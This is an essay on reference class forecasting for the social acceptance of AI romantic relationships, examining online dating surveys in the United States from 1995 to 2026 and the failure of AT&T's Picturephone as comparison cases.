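# Reference Classes for Forecasting the Social Acceptance of Intimate Technologies

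## What is being forecast and how reference classes work

Technologies of intimacy are tools people use to find, conduct or replace close relationships, such as dating websites, video calls and chatbots that act as romantic partners. Many met disapproval when they were new. It faded within a generation for some and persisted for others, so forecasters usually start from the histories of older technologies to predict what will happen to the newest one. That is now the AI relationship, an ongoing bond with an AI system that a person treats as romantic or intimate. The term AI companion covers both apps built for company, such as Replika, and general chatbots that users have come to treat as companions. People in AI relationships often face stigma, meaning disapproval of a person for something they do or are, which leads them to hide it. The forecasting question is whether that stigma will fade,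 and how fast.

In *The robots are here* (2023), Dehnert and Van Ouytsel, two communication researchers at Arizona State University, drew an analogy with online dating. Less than a decade earlier, they wrote, many couples who had met online would make up a different story about how they met. By 2023 online dating had become so ordinary that anyone who had not met a partner on Tinder, Grindr or Hinge was "an outlier". Conventions about romance can evidently change quickly, and they thought it likely that sexual and romantic relationships with AI systems and robots would become more common "in the not-so-distant future".

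The argument shifts between different subjects. The made-up stories are evidence about what couples would admit, while the remark about outliers is about how many people use the apps. That remark overstates their use, since most American couples in 2023 had met some other way. The conclusion is about the use of a different technology, and it includes no number or date, so almost any growth after April 2023 would make it true. The analogy may still be good, but testing it requires a clearer idea of what is supposed to change and a better method than picking one precedent.

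### Five meanings of acceptance

Someone who asks whether society will "accept" AI relationships may have any of five quantities in mind.

| Measure | Example question |
|---|---|
| Use | In the past year, have you had a romantic relationship with an AI system? |
| Approval of others' use | Is it all right for another adult to have one? |
| Willingness to disclose | If you have one, have you told a friend or relative? |
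| Knowing someone who does it | Do you personally know anyone who has one? |
| Legal recognition | Does the law give such a relationship any standing, for instance in marriage or inheritance? |

In the strict sense, acceptance is the share of a population that says a practice is all right for others, whether or not they would do it themselves. It may not rise as quickly as other measures, such as use and disclosure. Dehnert and Van Ouytsel's history shows a similar gap between those two measures, since couples were already using dating apps when they were still making up other stories for their friends about how they met.

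Measured use also depends on the time window. In a fixed group of people, the share who have ever done something cannot fall, even if the share who did it in the past year drops sharply. A fad that has ended will therefore still look popular in a survey that asks whether people have ever taken part.

The share of people who know someone in an AI relationship depends on both use and disclosure, so it can rise sharply while use stays flat. Suppose 2% of adults have an AI relationship and one in ten of them talks about it. A person with 50 acquaintances, drawn at random from the population, then has about a 10% chance of knowing of at least one case (1 − 0.998⁵⁰). If half of the 2% start to talk about it, the chance rises to about 40% with no change in use. Acquaintances cluster in reality, so the actual figures would be lower, but more disclosure could still look like a large rise in use.

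Laws can change abruptly. The US Supreme Court struck down the remaining state bans on interracial marriage in 1967, when most Americans still disapproved of such marriages. Governments can also regulate use without considering legal recognition. In February 2023 the Italian data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italian users' data. The developers then changed how the chatbot interacted with people, and Dehnert and Van Ouytsel recount that some users expressed grief much like that after a breakup.

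### The outside view

Forecasting from a set of past cases requires much more than drawing an analogy. The standard example comes from the 1970s, when the psychologist Daniel Kahneman assembled a team to write a textbook on judgment and decision making for Israeli high schools. After about a year, Kahneman asked everyone to write down how much longer a finished draft would take, and they guessed between one and a half and two and a half years. He then asked the team's curriculum expert, Seymour Fox, about other teams that had reached the same stage. Fox said that about 40% of them had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years. He rated the present team slightly below average. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later, and nobody ever used the book. Kahneman's *Beware the 'inside view'* calls the accuracy of Fox's figures in this instance a fluke, but argues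 that, in general, a well-chosen set of past cases at least shows roughly where the answer lies.

*Intuitive Prediction* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1977), a report for the US Defense Department, distinguishes two kinds of information. Singular information is evidence about the case at hand, such as the author, style and plot of a new novel. Distributional information is knowledge of how similar cases turned out, such as the sales of novels in general. People rely on singular information even when it is scanty, and they do so more when a case seems more unusual. *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (Kahneman and Lovallo, 1993) traces over-optimistic plans to the same habit of treating each problem as unique. A forecast based on the details of the case takes the inside view, while one based on the record of similar cases, called the reference class, takes the outside view.

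Reference class forecasting turns this into a procedure. The forecaster chooses a class of past cases with known outcomes, then sets out the distribution of those outcomes, with its average and its spread. Next the forecaster uses the particulars of the new case to judge where in that distribution it belongs. That judgment will usually be too extreme, so the final step pulls it back toward the class average, by an amount that depends on how well such judgments have predicted outcomes before:

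forecast = class average + ρ × (own estimate − class average)

Here ρ is the correlation between past predictions and past outcomes. The forecast is the class average if ρ is 0, because the forecaster's impressions then have no predictive value, and the forecaster's own estimate if ρ is 1. In Kahneman and Tversky's example, an editor expects a book to sell 12,000 copies, while books of its type average 4,000. About 80% of the time, the editor would correctly guess which of two manuscripts will sell more, which gives a rough ρ of 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6. The forecast is 4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000), or 8,800 copies.

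A later version of this step has the arithmetic backwards. Lovallo and Kahneman's 2003 article in the *Harvard Business Review*, which Collins quotes at length in *The outside view*, adjusts an intuitive forecast of $95 million in ticket sales for a film, using a class average of $40 million and a correlation of 0.6. It arrives at $62 million, but the 1977 rule gives $73 million. Under the 2003 formula, a forecaster with a perfect record would have to discard the forecast and report the class average.

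The correlation between a forecaster's predictions and actual outcomes also determines how far the forecaster can narrow the range of outcomes. Under standard statistical assumptions, the interval for a single case is √(1 − ρ²) times as wide as the interval for its class, where ρ is that correlation. A correlation of 0.4 narrows the interval by only 8%, and one of 0.6 narrows it by 20%. Halving the width requires a correlation of about 0.87, so a forecast for a new case keeps most of the spread among past cases unless the forecaster's predictions track outcomes very closely.

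Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, described the first practical use of reference class forecasting, in British transport planning. The reference class for roads held 172 completed projects, a fifth of which had overrun their budgets by more than 32%. A promoter willing to accept a one-in-five risk of overrun therefore had to add 32% to the estimate, raising a £100 million budget to £132 million. In 2004 the engineering firm Ove Arup applied the rail figures to a planned tram line in Edinburgh. The promoters had estimated its cost at about £320 million, but past rail projects implied a budget of £357 million for an even chance of avoiding an overrun and £400 million for a four-in-five chance.

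How well this method applies to the acceptance of a new kind of relationship is uncertain. Kahneman and Tversky suggested their procedure before anyone had evaluated it systematically. Some later evidence supports it. Collins reports that in a 2012 study of private equity decisions by Lovallo and colleagues, an outside view did better than a few analogies familiar to the decision maker. But Flyvbjerg concedes that the outside view can miss unprecedented outcomes, and that a reference class is harder to choose for "new and unfamiliar technologies", a description that fits AI relationships fairly well. Kahneman and Tversky respond to the complaint that the method hardly ever predicts an exceptional outcome by arguing that a forecaster who tries to catch the few exceptions will wrongly flag many ordinary cases.

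They also suggest changing the quantity being forecast when cases look too different to compare. Development costs in two industries may have little in common, but the percentage by which each project exceeds its budget reflects the same human failings in both. For intimate technologies, this would mean forecasting the yearly change in approval, or the number of years until half of adults approve, instead of the level of approval in a particular year.

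### One case, many classes

Choosing the reference class is a harder problem. As Hájek (2007) points out in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, an event can be described in various ways, and its probability can change with the description. Philosophers had usually treated this as a problem for frequentism, the view that probabilities are frequencies, but Hájek argues that rival accounts face versions of it too. These include subjectivism, which treats a probability as a person's degree of belief, so forecasters still face the problem when they call their number a personal judgment.

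The novel in Kahneman and Tversky's example could be classed with other books by the same author, books on the same topic, or all hardcover novels. The widest class has the most data, but its members may have little in common with the book being forecast. The author's own books are the most natural comparison, but there may be only a few of them. The obvious class is also not always the right one. In Lovallo and Kahneman's example, a manager planning an olefin plant (olefins are basic chemicals for making plastics) with a new processing technology will think first of existing olefin plants, but other kinds of chemical plant that also started up with new technology may be a better guide.

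It is unclear whether it matters more that AI relationships are romantic or that one partner is a machine. As a new way of conducting a love life, they belong with online dating, which has lost most of its stigma. As a sexual technology, they belong with what Dehnert and Van Ouytsel call sextech, whose users, they say, still face stigma even though most people now accept sex toys. Their article includes both classes, which suggest different outcomes, but bases its forecast only on the more encouraging one, online dating. AI relationships could also be classed as one-sided attachments, alongside devotion to celebrities and fictional characters.

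A reference class can contain plenty of data and still be irrelevant. In Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 2/19/24* (2024), the blogger Scott Alexander tested an AI forecasting system that starts from a base rate and adjusts it for recent news. Asked whether the politician Nikki Haley would win the 2028 US presidential election, the system looked up how often she had won past elections. The rate was 71%, mostly from races in South Carolina, and had almost no bearing on whether she would win the presidency.

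*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, a 2025 paper, argues that statistical tools can reduce the problem for someone who makes many predictions at once but cannot solve it for an individual case. The future of AI relationships is an individual case. In *Taboo "Outside View"*, an essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies dangers from advanced AI, Daniel Kokotajlo argues that other methods have gained undeserved prestige from reference class forecasting. These include analogy, which relies on a small sample and weaker similarities, and the feeling that an idea is too weird to come true. Arguments about AI relationships use both methods. Some compare them with online dating, which is an analogy based on a single case, while others rely on the conviction that nobody normal will ever date a chatbot, which is not based on any cases.

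### Selection on success

A forecaster who has chosen a reference class may still fill it with the wrong members. Online dating comes to mind because it is everywhere, while a device that embarrassed its few buyers and then disappeared does not. In an invented example, twenty intimate technologies appear over fifty years and five lose their stigma, so the true rate is 25%. A forecaster who remembers all five successes but only three of the other fifteen would assemble a class of eight with a success rate of 63%.

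Seymour Fox's answer was useful because it included the failures. If Fox had recalled only the curricula that reached classrooms, the team would have heard "seven to ten years" with no hint that it might never finish. Leaving out failures also distorts estimates of speed, because a technology whose stigma never lifted has no date of acceptance. Any average of how long acceptance takes excludes it and comes out too short.

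Selecting cases by their outcome also distorts explanations of that outcome. Denrell and Kovács (2015), in *The Effect of Selection Bias in Studies of Fads and Fashions*, observed that most such studies look only at things that were once popular. Using simulations and the text archive of the *New York Times*, they showed that leaving out practices that never caught on biases estimates of what drives popularity. Geddes (1990), in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, had found a similar problem in political science. She took three highly regarded studies that had picked their cases by outcome, tested their arguments on cases chosen without regard to outcome, and reached different conclusions each time.

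As part of their argument, Dehnert and Van Ouytsel point out that dating apps met scepticism at first, as AI partners do now. This resemblance helps the forecast only if the technologies that failed met less scepticism, or a different sort. If people ridicule nearly every intimate technology at first, early ridicule doesn't help predict which ones they will come to accept.

### What makes a comparison informative

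A past case can help forecast the social acceptance of AI relationships if it has a dated start, a survey question that pollsters repeated in the same words, and a known outcome.

The start date matters because practices have to be compared at the same age. Kahneman could use Fox's answer because he had asked about teams at the same stage as their own. The starting point for AI relationships is open to dispute. At the end of 2026, the practice is nine years old if it began with Replika's launch in 2017, but four if it began with ChatGPT's in November 2022. If online dating began with Match.com's launch in 1995, the equivalent year for comparison is 2004 in the first case and 1999 in the second.

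Recent polling on AI falls short in its wording. Mitchell (2026), in *AI Companion Apps Are a Dating Deal-Breaker for Many Singles*, reported on a survey of 1,000 American singles, most of whom saw AI companion apps as a red flag in dating. The sponsor was Match Group, which owns Tinder and Hinge and has a commercial interest in that answer. A month later Fike (2026), in *Men Are Flirting With AI Chatbots More Than You Think, Survey Reveals*, covered a survey about flirting with chatbots and whether it counts as cheating. Both surveys touch on disapproval, but a person could consider flirting with a chatbot cheating for a married man and see nothing wrong with it for a single one. Neither question measures acceptance in the strict sense, and the two results can't be combined to show a trend because the questions differ.

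A practice whose outcome is still unknown makes a poor reference case, because using it requires a second forecast. The outcome also has to be measured in the terms the forecaster cares about. Rising use, for example, is weak evidence of whether people will tell others about their use. Of the usual comparisons, online dating comes closest to meeting all three conditions, because it has a known start date, pollsters have asked Americans about it since the mid-2000s, and its outcome is largely known.

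## Online dating in the United States, 1995 to 2026

People used technology to look for partners long before the web. Personal ads are nearly as old as newspapers, and *The Virtues and Downsides of Online Dating* (Anderson, Vogels and Turner, 2020) also mentions the videocassette dating services of a few decades earlier. In 1965 two Harvard students started Operation Match, which used a questionnaire and a computer to match people for $3. None of these displaced meeting through friends, which was the most common way heterosexual Americans met their partners from the end of the Second World War until about 2013.

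Match.com opened in 1995, eHarmony in 2000 and Plenty of Fish in 2003. Consumer spending on dating sites rose from $40 million in 2001 to about $470 million in 2004, when it exceeded spending on every other kind of paid online content except pornography. Grindr, a phone app for gay men, appeared in 2009. The older sites released their own apps in 2010, and Tinder followed in 2012.

Early newspaper coverage focused on deception and neglect. *Online Dating* (Madden and Lenhart, 2006) quotes a Florida paper that warned "cyberdaters" in February 1995 that the woman they were flirting with might be a man, and a 1999 *Washington Post* article about heavy internet users who pushed their families aside. In June 2003 a front-page *New York Times* headline announced that online dating was shedding its stigma, but two years later 29% of American internet users still agreed that people who used dating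 sites were "desperate".

### The Pew surveys

That 29% comes from the Pew Research Center's first detailed survey of online dating. Pew ran it in autumn 2005, ten years after Match.com opened, partly because there was little national data on attitudes. There is therefore no baseline for online dating's first decade, the stage AI relationships are at now.

Pew repeated the survey in 2013, 2015, 2019 and 2022. The results appear, respectively, in *Online Dating & Relationships* (Smith and Duggan, 2013), *15% of American adults have used online dating sites* (Smith, 2016), a report by Anderson and colleagues, and *From Looking for Love to Swiping the Field* (McClain and Gelles-Watnick, 2023). The two attitude columns in the table give the share of internet users who agreed, with the share of all adults in parentheses where Pew published it.

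| Survey | Mode and sample | Ever used | "Good way to meet people" | Users are "desperate" | Knows a user (all adults) | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sept–Dec 2005 | Phone, 3,215 adults | 11% of internet users, on a broader question | 44% | 29% | 31% | Madden and Lenhart |
| Apr–May 2013 | Phone, 2,252 adults | 11% of adults | 59% (56%) | 21% (23%) | 42% | Smith and Duggan |
| June–July 2015 | Phone, 2,001 adults | 15% of adults | 62% (59%) | 19% (23%) | 41% | Smith |
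| Oct 2019 | Web panel, 4,860 adults | 30% of adults | – | – | – | Anderson and colleagues |
| July 2022 | Web panel, 6,034 adults | 30% of adults | – | – | – | McClain and Gelles-Watnick |

The column for use is the hardest to read. It looks flat from 2005 to 2013, but only because the question changed. In 2005 Pew counted anyone who had gone to a dating website "or other site where you can meet people online", and 7% of the people it counted named MySpace, a social network. The 11% of internet users who said yes were about 8% of all adults. When Pew asked only about dating sites, it got 3% of adults in 2008, 6% in 2009 and 9% in 2013. The share of adults who have ever done something can hardly fall from 8% to 3% in three years, so most of that drop must be due to wording. On the narrower question, use tripled in five years. (Pew did publish a 3% figure for 2005, but it is the share of partnered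 internet users who had met their partner online.)

The next break comes between 2015 and 2019, when reported use doubled. Pew had switched from telephone interviews to a web panel, a standing group of people who answer questionnaires online, and had changed the wording of its questions. Anderson and colleagues warn about both changes but still conclude that online dating had grown. People often admit less to an interviewer than in an online questionnaire when the subject embarrasses them. If that happened here, the phone surveys undercounted users most when the stigma was strongest, and some of the apparent growth in use came from people answering more candidly.

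The 2019 survey offers a rough check on the earlier phone surveys. Of those who had ever used a dating site or app, 38%, or about 11% of all adults, said they had last done so more than five years earlier. So at least 11% of adults had tried online dating and given it up by late 2014. The phone surveys put the total who had ever tried it at 11% in 2013 and 15% in 2015, which leaves only three or four points for people who had started by late 2014 and were still using it afterwards. Yet 18% of adults in the 2019 survey had used a site or app within the previous five years, and it is unlikely that so few of them had started by late 2014. Memory for dates is poor, but the phone surveys probably missed some users.

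Pew's attitude questions kept the same wording from 2005 to 2015, but the group they covered changed. In 2005 Pew asked only internet users. Measured on the same group in both years, the share who called online dating a good way to meet people rose by three points from 2013 to 2015, which is about the size of the sampling error. Comparing the 59% of internet users who said this in 2013 with the 59% of all adults who said it in 2015 makes it look as if nothing changed. Adults who were not online judged online daters much more harshly. In 2015, 87% of adults used the internet, and 19% of these called online daters desperate, compared with 23% of all adults, which implies that about half of offline adults called them desperate.

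Most of the measured change in attitudes came between 2005 and 2013. Among internet users, approval of online dating as a way to meet people rose by 15 points, while the share who disagreed fell by ten points and the share with no opinion fell by five. The share who thought online daters were desperate fell by eight points. Among all adults, that share was 23% in both 2013 and 2015. Pew's later reports replaced the question with others, such as questions about safety, so the series that comes closest to measuring stigma ends in 2015.

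None of these questions strictly measures acceptance. "Good way to meet people" is about the method, and a person can think it a poor method without minding that a neighbour uses it. "Desperate" is a judgment of the users themselves, but it expresses pity as much as disapproval. Neither question records whether couples told their friends the truth about how they had met, which is the change that Dehnert and Van Ouytsel's analogy starts from.

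### How couples met

Better evidence on use comes from sociologists' surveys of how couples met. Rosenfeld, Thomas and Hausen (2019), in *Disintermediating your friends*, combined two national surveys, from 2009 and 2017, with no respondents in common. Each asked people to write, in their own words, how and where they had met their partner. In 2017, people without a current partner answered about their most recent one. The first survey collected 2,495 answers about heterosexual couples and the second 2,997.

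Coders sorted the answers into nine categories, including meeting online, through friends, and in a bar or restaurant. An answer could fall into several categories, so a couple whose friend had forwarded an online profile counted under both "online" and "friends". To check that the 2009 and 2017 coding matched, the 2017 coder recoded 569 of the older answers. Agreement on meeting online was almost perfect, with a kappa of 0.98 (kappa measures agreement between coders beyond chance, and 1 is complete agreement).

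About 22% of heterosexual couples who met in 2009 met online, compared with 39% of those who met in 2017. The share who met through friends fell from 33% in 1995 to 20% in 2017, and meeting online became more common than meeting through friends around 2013. An apparent rise in meeting at bars and restaurants came entirely from couples who had met online and then had their first date in one. Among same-sex couples, about 65% met online in 2017, and the 2009 survey had already found a similar share.

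Counting refusals to join the panel, the study's response rate was only 13% in 2009 and 11% in 2017. Those rates are normal for this kind of research, and Pew's 2019 rate was 5.3%. The study is also retrospective, so it would miss older online couples if couples who met online broke up sooner. However, Rosenfeld and colleagues had followed the 2009 couples over time and found that how they met did not affect whether they stayed together. People also tend to forget the friends who were around them long ago, so the true decline in introductions through friends would be larger than the measured one.

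The share of heterosexual couples meeting online rose steeply after 1995, stayed at around 22% from about 2005 to 2010, and then nearly doubled by 2017. Phone apps account for at least half of the growth after 2010. When Rosenfeld and Thomas published the 2009 results in 2012, the plateau looked like a ceiling. This was plausible because heterosexuals can assume that most people they meet are potential partners in principle, so they have less need of a special place to look than gay men and lesbians do. Five flat years in a series like this are weak evidence of where it will end.

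The later waves of the survey do not extend the trend cleanly because they followed up with the 2017 respondents instead of drawing a fresh sample. *How Couples Meet and Stay Together 2017* (Rosenfeld, Thomas and Hausen, 2023) reports that 2,107 of them took part in 2020 and 1,722 in 2022. *Most American Couples Meet Online, Survey Shows*, from the Daily Citizen, a publication of the Christian advocacy group Focus on the Family, cites this project for the figure that more than half of couples who met in 2021 met online. That may well be right, but most people in the panel already had partners in 2017, so the new couples from any single year must be few, especially during a pandemic that kept people from dating. The 39% for 2017 remains the most reliable figure.

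### Whether attitudes or use came first

Whether use or acceptance came first depends on whose use is counted. Among people forming new relationships, use came first. By 2005 roughly a fifth of new heterosexual couples were meeting online, when internet users were still evenly split, 44% to 44%, on whether it was a good way to meet people. Among adults in general, acceptance came first. Attitudes improved most between 2005 and 2013, but by 2013 only 11% of adults had ever used a dating site or app. The larger rise in use came later, even if the change of survey mode exaggerates it.

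Online dating seems to have spread in three steps. A minority of daters took it up despite its reputation, its reputation improved while most people had yet to try it, and then many more people tried it. The early part of this account is guesswork, because there are no surveys of attitudes from 1995 or 2000. Attitudes may already have been improving before Pew began surveying them, as the *New York Times* thought.

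Online dating may have grown despite its stigma partly because it was private. Rosenfeld and colleagues point out that people may not want their mothers or friends to know about their dating, and that meeting a stranger online is more discreet than going out with a friend's friend. People could date online without waiting for others to approve. AI relationships are very similar in this respect, since a person can conduct one on a phone without anybody else knowing.

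### Why the stigma faded

The usual explanation for the declining stigma is that more people came to know someone who had found a partner online. Rosenfeld and colleagues give this explanation, though they cite Pew for it and not their own survey. The timing is consistent with it. Between 2005 and 2013, the share of adults who knew someone who had used online dating rose from 31% to 42%, and the share who knew someone in a long-term relationship that had started that way rose from 15% to 29%. Attitudes improved over the same period. From 2013 to 2015, both shares stayed flat and attitudes barely changed.

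That is a correlation across three surveys, and the causation could run the other way, with weaker stigma leading more couples to admit how they met. There is some reason to doubt that this was the main effect, because the share of partnered internet users who had met online doubled from 3% in 2005 to 6% in 2013, and the share of adults who knew such a couple also roughly doubled. The growth in couples is enough to explain that rise, without any change in how many of them told others. Seeing the practice succeed also seems to matter. Madden and Lenhart quote a letter to the *New York Times* from a woman who joined a dating site because a friend of a friend had met his fiancée there. She was about to marry a man she had found on it, and another acquaintance had since found a boyfriend the same way.

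Smartphones came too late to explain much of the improvement in attitudes toward online dating. The iPhone went on sale in 2007, but by spring 2013, when most of the measured improvement had already happened, only 3% of adults had ever used a dating app. Over the next two years that share tripled, and among 18- to 24-year-olds it rose from 5% to 22%, but the share of adults who called online daters desperate did not change. Phones increased use by making the service portable and showing people who was nearby. Apps may have reduced the remaining stigma after 2015, but Pew's data cannot show whether they did because Pew had dropped the question by then.

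The larger pool of partners is a better explanation of online dating's use than of its reputation. The advantage of a larger pool grows as more people join, and it is greatest for those whose possible partners are scarce, which is why same-sex couples moved online early and in large numbers. But if the size of the pool had changed people's minds, the belief that online dating helps people find a better match should have risen along with it. Among internet users, that belief went from 47% in 2005 to 53% in 2013 and stayed there, a much smaller gain than the 15 points for "good way to meet people". Convenience may explain more of the change in reputation. The share who thought online dating was easier and more efficient than other ways of meeting rose from 33% in 2005 to 48% in 2015, so some of the new goodwill may reflect a practical judgment that the sites had become useful.

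The pandemic is the weakest candidate explanation for the acceptance of online dating, because it started seven years after the attitudes Pew measured had levelled off. It closed bars and offices where people might otherwise have met, but Pew's surveys show no surge of first-time users. The share of adults who had ever used a dating site or app was 30% in both October 2019 and July 2022, in surveys that used the same kind of panel. Use in the past year was 11% in 2019 and 9% in 2022, although the second figure covers only the year from July 2021 and would miss a surge in the spring of 2020 that had since subsided. The pandemic may have made video dates and other habits more ordinary.

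### What did not fade

About a third of American adults have dated online, and that number has stopped rising. SSRS, a polling firm with its own panel, found 37% in 2024, 39% in 2025 and 37% in January 2026 (*The Public and Online Dating 2026*, 2026). These figures are higher than Pew's 30%, but the gap could come from the firms' different panels rather than a real increase, and each firm's series has been flat.

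Many adults who have never used online dating have had no occasion to, so the practice can be fully accepted even if the share who have used it stays flat at a third. In 2013 Smith and Duggan found that only 1% of people who had been with their partner for more than ten years had ever used a dating site or app, against 38% of those who were single and looking. Most adults have a partner at any given time, and many found theirs before the sites existed. Use is closer to its maximum among the young. In 2022, 53% of adults under 30 had used a dating site or app.

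Contempt for online dating has faded much more than worries about its safety. In 2005, 66% of internet users agreed that online dating was dangerous because it put personal information online. In 2015, 58% of adults thought it more dangerous than other ways of meeting people. These questions differ too much to show a trend, but when pollsters repeated a question, the share expressing concern rose. Pew found that 46% of adults thought dating sites and apps were an unsafe way to meet people in 2019, and 49% did in 2022. When SSRS asked about meeting someone from a site or app in person, 39% considered it unsafe in 2024 and 43% did in 2026. Both increases are small, and the SSRS one is barely outside the margin of error, but steady normalization would predict declines.

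The fear that online dating is unsafe has some basis in experience. Of the people who had used dating sites or apps by 2022, 48% had received unwanted sexual messages, persistent unwanted contact, insults or physical threats through them, as had 66% of women under 50. About half of all users thought they had come across a scammer. In the 2026 SSRS survey, 55% of women called meeting someone this way unsafe, compared with 30% of men. The stigma that online daters are "desperate" depends partly on ignorance and can fade as people meet ordinary users, but there is no reason to expect a fear that users themselves confirm to fade in the same way.

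The gap in opinion between users and non-users has not closed either. In 2015, 80% of users and 55% of non-users thought online dating was a good way to meet people. In 2019, 29% of users and 52% of non-users considered it unsafe. In a breakdown published by SSRS (2026), 53% of people who had never used a dating site or app thought it unsafe to meet someone from one, compared with 27% of former users and 15% of current users. Trying the apps may reassure people, but people who were less worried to begin with are also more likely to try them and keep using them, and a survey taken at one time cannot distinguish these explanations. Because users and non-users differ, the national average depends on how many respondents are users, and an increase in use can raise average approval even if no non-user changes their mind.

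Some users share the old prejudice against online dating. In 2015, 16% of users agreed that people who use dating sites are desperate, not far below the 24% of non-users who did.

### Dating app fatigue

Since 2025, news about dating apps has mostly been about people tiring of them. Worldwide revenue fell that year for the first time, according to Marketplace's *Dating apps are refocusing in hopes of regaining users* (2026), and Bumble has agreed to a sale that will take it off the stock exchange. StockStory's *Why Match Group (MTCH) Stock Is Falling Today* (2026) reported that Match Group had 13.3 million paying users worldwide in the second quarter of 2026, 5.7% fewer than a year earlier. The number fell again in the third quarter. However, trend.at's *Match-Aktie nach Umsatzprognose unter Druck* (2026) describes signs of stabilisation at Tinder and continued growth at Hinge. The companies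 have responded to the decline with in-person events and AI. Grindr now sells a $120-a-month tier that assesses compatibility and recommends dates.

In July 2026, Rasmussen Reports' *Most Still Don’t Care for Dating Apps* (2026) found that 29% of adults had a favourable opinion of dating apps and 47% an unfavourable one, much the same as in 2022. When Pew surveyed attitudes in 2005, people looked down on those who went online to find a partner, but the complaint now is about the apps themselves, and many users share it. As early as 2019, 45% of those who had used a dating site or app in the past year said that it had left them frustrated, and 28% hopeful.

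Despite the falling revenue, American surveys so far do not show a clear decline in the use or acceptance of online dating. In the SSRS data, 13% of adults had used a dating site or app within the past year in 2024, and 12% in 2026. The share of adults who thought relationships that start online were just as successful as others went from 61% to 58% over the same period, a change within the margin of error. Among Americans who had ever used a dating site or app, the share who had been in a committed relationship with someone they met there rose from 42% to 50%. Revenue can fall without a drop in use if people stop paying but keep using the apps, and Match Group's figures cover the whole world. Marketplace interviewed a 27-year-old in Chicago who distrusts the profiles she sees and was unnerved by a date who had taken ketamine, but who intends to keep swiping because the apps still feel essential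 to dating.

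## Video calling, from the Picturephone to the pandemic

Online dating became the most common way for heterosexual Americans to meet a partner within twenty years of Match.com's launch. Video calling took about fifty years to go from its first commercial service to general use, even though it never carried much stigma. AT&T, which then ran most of the American telephone system, sold that first service as Picturephone. *Our love affair with the videophone* puts the company's research and development spending at about $500 million between 1966 and 1973 alone.

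### Forecasts and subscribers

The public first tried the Picturephone in 1964, when AT&T linked booths at the New York World's Fair to an exhibit at Disneyland. Nearly 700 visitors answered a survey after their calls. Most rated the device highly, a majority saw a need for it in their business, and 45% saw one at home. That year AT&T also opened public booths in New York, Chicago and Washington. A three-minute call cost between $16 and $27, according to Invention & Technology's *Sometimes A Dumb Notion*, and few people wanted one at that price.

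AT&T then designed a set for offices. *The Picture of the Future*, a 1969 special issue of Bell Labs' magazine, describes a black-and-white picture of about 250 lines on a screen roughly five inches square. Each set needed two more pairs of wires than an ordinary telephone, and a device about every mile along them to correct the signal. In the introduction, Julius Molnar, the laboratory's executive vice president, predicted that the Picturephone would displace existing means of communication before the end of the century, much as the telephone had displaced letters and telegrams. He also hoped it would ease city traffic.

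Commercial Picturephone service began in Pittsburgh on 30 June 1970. It cost $160 a month, including 30 minutes of calls (Engadget). Eight companies had 38 sets at the launch (Historic Pittsburgh, 1970), and a year later the city had 33. Utley's *The Perils Of Market Research* quotes figures that Molnar gave colleagues in March 1972, when Pittsburgh had 30 sets and Chicago had 166, with another 128 on order. Chicago reached those numbers only after a vigorous sales campaign and a 50% discount. By July 1974, five sets remained in Pittsburgh (BizTech, 2017).

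| Target date | AT&T's forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 100,000 sets | About 450 in use in 1973 |
| 1980 | 1 million | Marketing had effectively ended by 1976 |
| Mid-1980s | 3 million | Attempts to revive the service had failed to create a mass market |

Accounts differ on the first target for the Picturephone. Digital Trends puts it at 50,000 sets in 25 cities, which was still more than a hundred times too high.

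In the World's Fair survey, 29% of business users said they would be interested at $60 to $80 a month. AT&T charged $160 a month, twice the upper figure, so even taken at face value the answers gave little information about demand at the real price. Chicago came closer to a test, because if the discount there applied to the $160 rate, customers paid about $80, and 46 of them signed up. In autumn 1971 another study for AT&T made the opposite mistake and concluded that mobile phones had no market at any price.

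Elton (1991), in *Forecasting the Demand for New Broadband Services*, saw no evidence that surveys of potential users help predict demand. He also warned against forecasting from the growth curve of an earlier product, because this assumes the new product will succeed and so gives only an upper bound. The same criticism applies to forecasting AI relationships from the growth curve of online dating.

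### Why the Picturephone failed

Wymbs and Schnaars (2004), in *On the persistence of lackluster demand*, attribute the low demand to a combination of price, a weak economy, the small number of people a subscriber could call, the lack of any real need, and a dislike of being watched. Others mainly blame one of these causes.

The best evidence that price mattered comes from Chicago, where the price was halved and there were five times as many sets as in Pittsburgh. But Chicago is also a much bigger city, and the numbers were tiny even there. Noll, in *Anatomy of a failure* (1992), argued that cost and technology had little to do with the failure. He had done market research at AT&T and thought that a picture added little to a phone call and sometimes made it worse. Later products lend this some support. In 1992 AT&T brought out a $1,500 videophone that worked over ordinary telephone lines,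 and it also failed, though it was still expensive. Companies in the 1990s bought expensive videoconferencing systems that then typically sat unused, according to Wiegand and Sullivan, in *The picturephone is here. Really*. The purchase price doesn't explain why staff ignored equipment their company already owned.

Picturephone subscribers had very few people to call. Pittsburgh had no long-distance service, so at the launch a subscriber could reach at most 37 other sets, some of them in the same company. If this was the main obstacle, the Picturephone should have done better inside a closed group whose members all had one, and to some extent it did. Bethany-Garfield Hospital in Chicago ran a system from 1973 to 1976 that carried up to 1,800 calls a month. But when Noll and Woods (1979), in *The use of picturephone service in a hospital*, asked the more frequent users to rate its features,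 they put fast access first, which a good intercom might also have given them. Elton mentions another successful trial, in the criminal justice system in Phoenix, Arizona. It did not spread either, and he suspected that the settings of such trials, or the effort put into them, were unusual.

The evidence that people were reluctant to be seen is mostly anecdotal. Noll used to poll his lecture audiences, according to his account reproduced in NYU Poly Archives' *The PicturePhone*. Some people raised a hand when he asked whether they would like to see the other caller, but hardly anyone did when he asked who wanted to be seen, and a number said they would pay extra not to have video. These polls were informal, and Noll was a known critic of the product. But Bell Labs had noticed the problem too. The 1969 set had a button that replaced the caller's picture with a pattern of bars, and the magazine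 described not wanting to be seen as "a frequent concern of housewives". The communications scholar Hannah Spaulding, whose work Bunk summarises, links the failure to worries about privacy and to pressure on women about how they and their homes looked. Men also avoided the camera at work. Rudi Kompfner, a Bell Labs engineer, used to put a photograph of himself in front of his Picturephone and walk about the office during calls.

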